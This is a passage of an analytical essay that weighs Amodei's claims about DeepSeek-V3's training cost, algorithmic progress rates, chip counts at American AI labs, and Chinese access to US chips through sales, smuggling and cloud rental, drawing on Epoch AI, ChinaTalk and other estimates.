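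An essay from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses this work to dispute Amodei's guess of fourfold savings a year, which would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years. Its author, who admits to having no experience of training language models, finds less than a tenfold gain since 2018 in the learning method itself, apart from the Transformer, and suspects double-counting. For example, a company using 60 percent of its chips' capacity might buy more chips and drop to 40 percent because they are harder to coordinate. If its engineers got back to 60, the company might record a multiplier of 1.5, although an outsider would see only that it had more chips. The total of 16,000 is a little unfair to Amodei, who offered 4 as the current rate and thought it had been lower before. But he doesn't make clear whether the 4 includes better hardware. If it does,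 DeepSeek could not benefit from part of the trend, because it trained V3 on a weakened version of the H100, and V3 owed more to its methods than a comparison with the trend suggests.

Some newer estimates are far higher than Amodei's. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, examined models from 2023 to 2025. It found that the compute needed to match an existing capability, with post-training included, fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year. V3 was catching up in this sense. A developer that follows others knows what can be done, and may be able to train on the outputs of stronger models. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecaster who signs as Eli reports that most estimates at fixed performance lie between 2.5 and 3.5 times a year,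 and gives a best guess of 6.3. Fourfold a year is a reasonable middle value, but it is too uncertain to settle whether one model was on trend.

### Training cost and the price of use

Amodei also says that V3's saving in training cost is less steep than the fall in price from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later, beat GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much. But training is a one-time cost to the developer, and the price customers pay for each use also depends on competition, profit margins and the size of the model. A company may spend extra on training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

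The price of using AI at a given level of performance has been falling faster than most estimates of the decline in training compute. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's measurements of the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

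The price decline is steepest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove such effects by looking only at open models and adjusting for cheaper hardware, and finds a decline of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts that figure for running models and suggests that distillation explains most of it, because small models that learn from the largest ones improve when those do.

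The tenfold fall in 15 months that Amodei cites therefore cannot be used to judge what V3 cost to train. Neither can the most striking comparison on DeepSeek's side, the price of R1 against that of o1. OpenAI was almost alone in selling a reasoning model in late 2024, so its price may not have been close to its costs.

### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei's calculation has two steps. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote. At fourfold a year, training an equally good model should have become cheaper by a factor of

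$$4^{9/12} \approx 2.8 \quad \text{to} \quad 4^{12/12} = 4$$

which he rounds to 3–4. He then judges V3 to be worse than the American models by about a factor of two "on the scaling curve", meaning that the Americans' methods could have produced a model of V3's quality with half the compute. That doubles the expected saving to about 8. A model like V3 at an eighth of the cost would be "totally normal", and he concludes that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

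Amodei's one-eighth comparison depends on the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he gives only as "a few $10M's". If V3 cost $5.576 million, it was on trend only if Sonnet cost about $45 million or less. Without the discount for V3's lower quality, the limit is between $16 million and $22 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was on trend with the discount and ahead of the trend without it. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was ahead either way.

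The limit moves a great deal with the assumed rate:

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in training compute | Highest Sonnet cost at which V3 is on trend, if the models are equally good | The same, if V3 is 2x worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.68x | $8–9 million | $16–19 million |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.7x | $12–15 million | $23–30 million |
| Amodei's guess | 4x | $16–22 million | $32–45 million |
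| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, low end | 16x | $45–89 million | $89–178 million |

The dates are also slightly off. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, not at the end of January, and Amodei says the American models are 7 to 10 months older than V3. With that gap and his rate, the limits drop to $25–35 million with the discount and $13–18 million without it. "A few" tens of millions could easily exceed those limits.

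Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, attacked this part of the essay. In *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, he complains that Amodei sets DeepSeek's openly published numbers against a "vague" figure for Anthropic, and relies on internal tests that nobody else can see. He was also doubtful about the twofold discount, since Amodei admits that V3 is close to the best American models and stronger on some narrow tasks. (Wolf's larger objection, that Amodei ignores what it means for DeepSeek to publish its weights, does not concern cost.)

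Wolf's criticism of the calculation seems correct. If Sonnet cost between about $22 million and $32 million, whether V3 is on trend depends entirely on the discount, which rests on Anthropic's judgement. DeepSeek's own tests support the discount only in part. V3 came slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on engineering tasks and trailed it on factual questions in English, but it led on mathematics among models without long chains of thought. Wolf used Claude by default for complex coding, so he would presumably grant it some advantage there. He is less fair when he says Amodei claimed that closed companies had found all of DeepSeek's improvements long ago. Amodei wrote only that American companies would soon apply them "to the extent" that they hadn't already found them.

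One large American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, does have a published figure. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), it took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse performance. Nearly the whole difference comes from Llama using all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Meta released Llama only five months before V3, and a trend of fourfold savings a year would account for less than a factor of two over that time. But mixture of experts, the design that lets V3 use fewer parameters per token, was already several years old. The comparison may therefore show that Meta chose a compute-heavy design more than that DeepSeek broke with the trend. V3's position relative to the trend depends on which American model is used as the starting point.

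Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, agreed with Amodei in *AI Geopolitics debate!* (2025) that American companies would have matched DeepSeek's cost reductions "before too long", though he thought it embarrassing for them that a smaller company got there first. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on Hugging Face's community pages, called V3's cost "low, but not exceptionally low".

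The evidence supports that more modest claim. Training had been getting several times cheaper every year or so before V3, and DeepSeek's figure is about what one would expect if that trend continued. V3 may have been somewhat ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it, depending on a cost that only Anthropic knows, so Amodei's published evidence is not enough to support his "probably not even that."

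### R1-Zero

Amodei thought R1 essentially replicated o1. A participant in the LessWrong discussion also found it strange that he never mentioned R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model that learned to reason without human examples. The participant quoted the team behind ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, as calling R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1", and asked whether the big laboratories already knew that this approach would work.

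OpenAI had not published its method for o1, so R1-Zero was a new result to outsiders, whether or not it was news at OpenAI or Anthropic. The result also has some bearing on cost, because if a model can learn to reason without people writing out solutions, its developer needs less expert labour and more chips and checkable problems. R1-Zero took about two-thirds of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1.

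This makes DeepSeek look more inventive than Amodei acknowledged, but it doesn't contradict what he wrote about spending. He expected reasoning models to be cheap to train for only a short time, because the method was new and raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. DeepSeek's $294,000 falls within that range. He also expected companies to soon spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this stage, so a low cost in January 2025 would be a poor guide to the cost of later models.

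### Whether the case for controls needs the claim

One step of Amodei's argument depends on V3's training cost being roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. He writes that DeepSeek's releases don't change the number of chips needed to build very powerful AI, because forecasts had always allowed for falling costs. A large, unexpected saving would lower that number.

But even if Amodei was wrong about V3, the effect on chip forecasts is limited. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $60 million to train and V3 was just as good. V3 would then be about 11 times cheaper, while the trend predicts a fourfold drop in cost over a full year, so DeepSeek would have cut costs by a further factor of about 2.7. A forecast of three million chips would fall to 1.1 million. Alternatively, three million chips would be enough to train a model expected eight or nine months later. Either change would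 matter to a planner, but 1.1 million chips is still more than 20 times DeepSeek's reported fleet.

The relative position of the two countries depends even less on V3's exact cost. American companies can adopt DeepSeek's methods too, so a tenfold advantage in chips stays tenfold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from V3 that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt progress. Amodei can accept this, because he judged the controls by whether they could keep millions of chips out of China.

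The general rate at which costs fall matters much more, and it creates a difficulty for Amodei, because a faster rate makes V3 look more ordinary but also lets a country with few chips catch up sooner. At his rate, having a tenth of the compute implies a delay of 20 months. At the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, the delay would be about 28 months. If costs fall 16-fold a year, V3 would be unremarkable even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost $80 million and the twofold discount were right, but the delay would be only 10 months.

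## Whether very powerful AI needs millions of chips, and by when

By December 2026, several American companies had the millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars that Amodei thought very powerful AI would require. That AI did not yet exist, though a year of his 2026–2027 window remained. So nobody knows yet whether building it requires millions of chips, or whether that many would be enough.

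### Why cheaper training might not save chips

In the coding example that Amodei uses, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of the tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60 percent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so with a budget of $B$ million dollars and a compute multiplier of $m$, the score is

$$S = 20 + 20\log_{10}(mB)$$

A twofold multiplier raises the score of a $100 million model from 60 to about 66. Amodei expects companies to build the better model rather than save money, and then to increase the budget as well.

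The formula explains the first choice better than the second. Going from $100 million to $1 billion adds 20 points whether or not anyone has found the multiplier, so the discovery alone gives a company no new reason to spend more. It would give one only if points near the top of the scale were worth more than those lower down, as Amodei believes they are. He thinks spending ten times more may raise a model from the level of an undergraduate to that of someone with a PhD, and that the systems at the top of the scale are so valuable that only a company's finances limit what it spends.

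Others argued that more efficient AI would increase demand for chips. The idea dates to 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found new uses for cheaper power. On 27 January 2025, as Nvidia's shares fell, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" The economist Nouriel Roubini, quoted in Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025), also expected DeepSeek to massively increase demand for computing power.

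Whether the Jevons effect occurs depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose better methods let a chip produce $m$ times as many answers, and the price of an answer falls by the same factor. If a 1 percent price cut raises use by about $\varepsilon$ percent, use grows by a factor of $m^{\varepsilon}$, and the number of chips needed changes by

$$\frac{m^{\varepsilon}}{m} = m^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

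If AI becomes four times as efficient, companies need twice as many chips when the price elasticity of demand for AI, $\varepsilon$, is 1.5, and half as many when it is 0.5. Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) calls it "at best, questionable" that demand would respond strongly enough to raise total chip use. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) is more neutral, concluding only that total chip use could rise or fall and that nobody should assume it will fall.

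Amodei's claim also differs from the Jevons effect, in which people use more of a product because it has become cheaper. He expects companies to build a better product. Digitopoly predicted that more efficient models would raise demand for the chips that run them but not for the chips that train them, whereas Amodei's argument requires training to grow too.

*Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles much of the data on AI chips, makes a better case for that claim. It distinguishes methods that improve the best model a large budget can buy from methods that mainly let more developers reach an existing level of capability. Distillation mostly does the second. DeepSeek-V3's main innovations should still work at much larger scales, so they make a very large training run more attractive.

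The same essay warns against relying on the Jevons paradox. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use, and more economical cars have simply made driving cheaper. Spending on computing equipment grew to about 1 percent of GDP by 2000 as prices collapsed, but its share then shrank, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Spending on AI could level off in the same way if models stopped improving at roughly the level of a good chatbot. Epoch AI thought this unlikely because AI may replace labour, and wages and other pay make up about 60 percent of US GDP, compared with about 0.6 percent for computing hardware.

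So far spending has risen, as Amodei predicted. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that computing was getting much cheaper but use was growing even faster, and that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year. This counts against the prediction of early 2025 that efficiency would make the chips unnecessary. It doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase, because fast-growing revenue and investors' hopes would have raised spending anyway.

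Money, the limit Amodei named, has not stopped the growth yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for Anthropic to lease. Most of the lenders wanted protection, so Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for its computing even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. Amodei has been more cautious in practice than his theory suggests. Kim quotes him in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* as saying that Anthropic spends "somewhat less than some of the other players".

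### What the "millions" are for

An AI company uses its chips for the final training run of a model, for experiments, for reinforcement learning and for serving users. The final run is the part that outsiders can estimate best. The largest one Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's Mythos probably took more. An estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, assumes 200,000 H100s that each do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and run at 40 percent of that for three months, or about 7.9 million seconds:

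$$200{,}000 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times (7.9 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{27}$$

That is about 400 times as many operations as V3 needed, but the run would still use well under a million chips. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost just under $900 million.

Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, and that other laboratories follow the same pattern. The amount used for reinforcement learning is harder to measure because published estimates do not separate it from other research and training.

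The share of computing that goes to serving users differs widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts it at roughly half for OpenAI in 2025. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate of less than a third for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, out of a total computing bill of $8.9 billion. Amodei wrote that companies devote efficiency gains "entirely" to training smarter models. This fairly describes Anthropic's priorities, but much of the growth at OpenAI has been the Jevons kind, with more people using more AI.

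A company that puts all its chips into one model has to give up its other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI thought it "would be pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to do a run of 10²⁷ operations when it had around 500,000 chips, because the run would have occupied about half of them for three months.

Amodei does not say which of these uses he means by "millions of chips". He writes of "making" very powerful AI, which sounds like training, but also says that American companies will "have" the chips, which sounds like all the chips they own or rent. His cost estimate fits the second reading, since a million chips would cost $20 billion to buy at about $20,000 each, the price implied by his figure for DeepSeek's chips.

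In an earlier essay, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Amodei wrote that the resources used to train the model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, and that this matched the clusters projected for about 2027. His "country of geniuses" therefore needs chips to run the copies as well as to train the model. Since the number of chips depends partly on how many copies are run, a figure in the millions is less of a threshold than it first appears. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, estimates that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, after large gains in efficiency. If so, a developer with a small fraction of the leader's chips could run a smaller country of geniuses, if it could train or steal the model.

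A single training run may later need millions of chips. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, projects that the largest run will grow to 2 × 10²⁸ operations by 2028. Under the assumptions used above for Mythos, that would take about three million H100s running for three months.

### What American companies have

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading. Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do per second at its peak. The roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, for example, amount to two million H100-equivalents. The estimates for the end of 2025 cover chips that the companies used, whether or not they owned them:

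| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable, because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, allowing for better chips. The figure for Google DeepMind is much less certain, because Google rents out many of its roughly five million H100-equivalents and uses others for purposes such as recommending videos.

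During 2026 the leading labs moved well past a million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and infers that their computing power will roughly quadruple again. That would give OpenAI roughly seven million H100-equivalents and Anthropic nearly five million. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

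Contracts extend much further into the future. Anthropic's amended stock-market filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

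Amodei said multiple American companies would "definitely" have millions of chips in 2026 or 2027, and he was right, at least if chips are counted in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is lower because many are more powerful than the H100. He was also right about the tens of billions of dollars.

### How close the models are

The best models have come a long way towards Amodei's description in mathematics and programming. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that the model scored 97.6 percent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. The newsletter also reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought artificial general intelligence had arrived. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate a computer.

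Results on ordinary paid work are much weaker. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best score of 15.8 percent, by Anthropic's Fable 5, up quickly from 2.5 percent when the index first appeared. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

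The staff test covers work at only one organisation, and the freelance projects are weighted towards design and video, where language models are at a disadvantage. But the "almost all things" in Amodei's forecast has to include such work, so a model that outperforms nearly every human at mathematics but fails most freelance jobs does not yet meet it.

### Marcus on chips and the date

Gary Marcus objected in January 2025 that nobody knows whether very powerful AI will take millions of chips. The human brain manages flexible, general thinking on about 20 watts. Marcus wrote that with the right software, "hundreds or even dozens" of chips might be enough, and a smuggler could carry that many in a truck.

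The brain shows that a far more efficient design is possible. On the LessWrong estimate, 200,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 300 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per chip, which is 75 times as much as a brain. But we can't tell from the brain when anyone will find such a design, or how many chips the search will take. Most of the computing used for research already goes toward looking for better methods.

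Amodei's guess about falling costs supports Marcus in the long run. Training a model equal to the best of 2026 on 200 chips instead of 200,000, in the same three months, would require a thousandfold gain in efficiency. That would take five years at fourfold a year, or seven at the slower rate of 2.7-fold. If the trend lasted, a few hundred chips might therefore be enough by the early 2030s, though the companies with millions of chips would presumably have something better by then. Marcus and Amodei thus disagree more about how soon a breakthrough could make a large stock of chips unimportant than about whether one could. Nothing by the end of 2026 suggests that the leading companies expect such a breakthrough.

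Marcus also called 2026–2027 "made up dates". He offered Amodei a $100,000 bet that AI smarter than almost all humans would not exist by the end of 2027, using criteria he had earlier drawn up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. If that deadline, still a year away, passes without such AI, the date will have been wrong, and millions of chips will not have been enough with the methods of the time. That outcome would not show whether dozens of chips could be enough with a better algorithm.

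### "Always two years away"

Jeffrey Ding, who has worked on AI governance since 2017, complains in ChinAI that he has heard the whole time that human-level AI is two years away. He calls it "always two years away from being two years away", and asks why the date moved from 2026 in Amodei's essay to 2028 in Anthropic's May 2026 paper.

The shift is smaller than Ding suggests. Amodei's original window ran to the end of 2027, and Anthropic later wrote that it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with an arrival in 2027. At most, the date slipped by a year in the 16 months between the two documents. Ding is right, though, that a policy built on a short window needs better support than a company's expectation, and Anthropic's paper offers little beyond the recent pace of progress. The failure of other people's forecasts since 2017 is weak evidence against Anthropic's,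 because AI models can do far more in 2026 than they could in 2017.

If very powerful AI is a decade or more away, the present growth in chips will probably slow long before it arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so fast partly because they started with a small share of the world's AI computing power, between 15 and 20 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their share will reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically by then.

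## How many American chips reach China: sales, smuggling and rented computing

Chinese companies can buy American AI chips legally, buy smuggled ones, or rent time on chips in data centres outside China. Amodei's argument is mostly about chips that enter China. By the best public estimates, Chinese companies had access to computing power from American chips equal to nearly two million H100s around the end of 2025, about half of it rented.

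### Licensed sales

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the AI chips that Chinese buyers had purchased legally from American companies, nearly all of them from Nvidia:

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
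| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD's chips | Various | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,966,000** | **about 460,000** |

If "millions of chips" meant AI chips of any kind, China had nearly reached that level through legal purchases alone. But three-quarters of those chips were H20s, which have about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic power. In total, the chips were equivalent to an estimated 395,000 to 570,000 H100s (90 percent range). This measure suits training better than running models because it ignores memory speed. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running a trained model.

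The rules still greatly reduced the arithmetic power Chinese companies could get for their money. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, or about $12,000 a chip. The same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the manufacturer's price in some of the smuggling cases Epoch AI lists. Those H100s would have had more than three times the total arithmetic power of the H20s.

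In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. The administration relented in July, but by then the Chinese government had its own objections. It restricted imports of the H20, and sales did not resume.

Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, and the Commerce Department began considering applications one by one in January 2026. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Licences reportedly allowed each customer 75,000 to 100,000 chips. In July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) found that more companies had obtained licences but deliveries were still negligible.

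Beijing then loosened its block a little. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That share had to stay in Hong Kong, which Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* describes as unable to power the chips.

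In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. At $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, which would raise the legal total by a fifth. But on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these products to China and expected no such sales in the next quarter. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

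This record counts against Amodei's claim that export controls are "the only thing" that can keep China from getting millions of chips. For about a year from the summer of 2025, Beijing blocked imports of chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell. Amodei could fairly reply that Beijing could lift its block, and that Washington was still withholding Blackwell, the more powerful generation that followed Hopper. Still, that year's low legal sales are weak evidence that American controls were working.

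### Smuggling

Amodei thought a smuggler could hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion. When he wrote this, large-scale smuggling was about a year old. In his *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen found no public evidence of it before October 2023, when the US banned the H800. Industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024. That summer, reporters interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

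In the biggest known smuggling case, US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the American server manufacturer Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of its servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that went to China, all shipped in April and May 2025, but alleges that most of the front company's servers went there. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips, half of them Blackwells, with the combined computing power of 141,000 H100s.

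Another possible case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion, while Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but nobody has shown that publicly.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started with the publicly alleged cases, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that figure because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The last step affects the estimate most. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and reporters find a quarter of all smuggled chips, which means multiplying the reduced figure by four, but the multiplier would be only 1.25 if they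 find 80 percent.

The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China, where reselling these chips is legal and fairly open, by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are lower but overlap:

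| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Their agreement is less reassuring because both later estimates build on the model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That model relied on thin evidence. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and calculated from the sellers' claims that they had about 100,000 H100s in stock, but it called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". One new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro charges broke.

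Epoch AI's figures make a rough test of the $10 billion limit possible. Its median is 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. If the earlier ones cost $25,000 each and the later ones about $31,000, the average in the Supermicro case, the trade was worth

$$169{,}000 \times \$25{,}000 + 280{,}000 \times \$31{,}000 \approx \$13\text{ billion}$$

The total would be about $6 billion at the low end of Epoch AI's range and $31 billion at the high end. So smugglers probably moved more than $10 billion of chips in two years, though no known network came near that amount alone. If Amodei meant a single operation, his claim holds, and the Supermicro case supports it, since investigators caught that $2.5 billion scheme. But a policy meant to keep chips out of China has to be judged by the total, and by that measure his limit was probably too low.

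It also matters how soon the authorities detect smuggling. One analysis in Epoch AI's research collection *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Billions of dollars of trade do leave traces, as Amodei expected, but Epoch AI published this comparison in September 2026, long after the servers had arrived.

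The evidence better supports Amodei's larger numbers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought fewer than half a million physical chips into China by the end of 2025, and nothing suggests smuggling anywhere near $100 billion. Smuggled chips are also harder to use in large clusters because Nvidia will not service them, though ChinaTalk thinks it is unclear how much of that work other engineers can do.

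Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged this before. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believes Nvidia has never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He also says that no company can stop smuggling alone. This is a problem for arguments that rely on good enforcement, because Nvidia knows more about where its chips go than almost anyone else.

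### Why renting was legal

American export law long covered the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. A company that rents a chip sends instructions and data to a computer abroad and gets results back, without receiving any of the three. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the exemption for rented computing to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the export rules did not apply to computing capacity supplied through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014.

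As a result, Nvidia could not sell an H100 to the Chinese internet company Alibaba, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy the same chip and rent it to Alibaba. The bureau could have set conditions on such rentals in the licences it gives to chip exporters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, finds that the bureau had not used this power, and suggests that officials did not yet see remote access as an urgent threat.

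Chinese companies were already renting computing power on a large scale when Amodei wrote his essay. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* on the AI Diffusion Framework that ByteDance was a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google. As far as the Carnegie Endowment can tell, Alibaba and ByteDance later trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The largest site in ChinaTalk's calculation is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. Smaller companies also rented chips abroad. INF Tech rented about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*.

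Distance does not seem to be a serious obstacle to using rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that they are much use for this, because of the delay in communicating with a distant data centre. But the chips, which exchange data constantly during training, can all be in the same building in Johor. Only the engineers are far away, and a short delay in their commands hardly matters. A reader of the article made a similar objection and thought that China's limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The experience of Alibaba and ByteDance also suggests that the distance is manageable.

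Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing Chinese customers rent, and the companies themselves may not have added it up. ChinaTalk estimates about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, based on what is known about particular data centres plus an allowance for unreported ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a wider range of 670,000 to about 9 million. The upper limit is the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, minus chips that their owners do not rent out, chips sold to China and chips that leading American laboratories use. The lower limit comes from deals that journalists and companies have disclosed, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

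The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably also rent chips in the United States, but it found little information about this. It suspects that they prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily on its own territory.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

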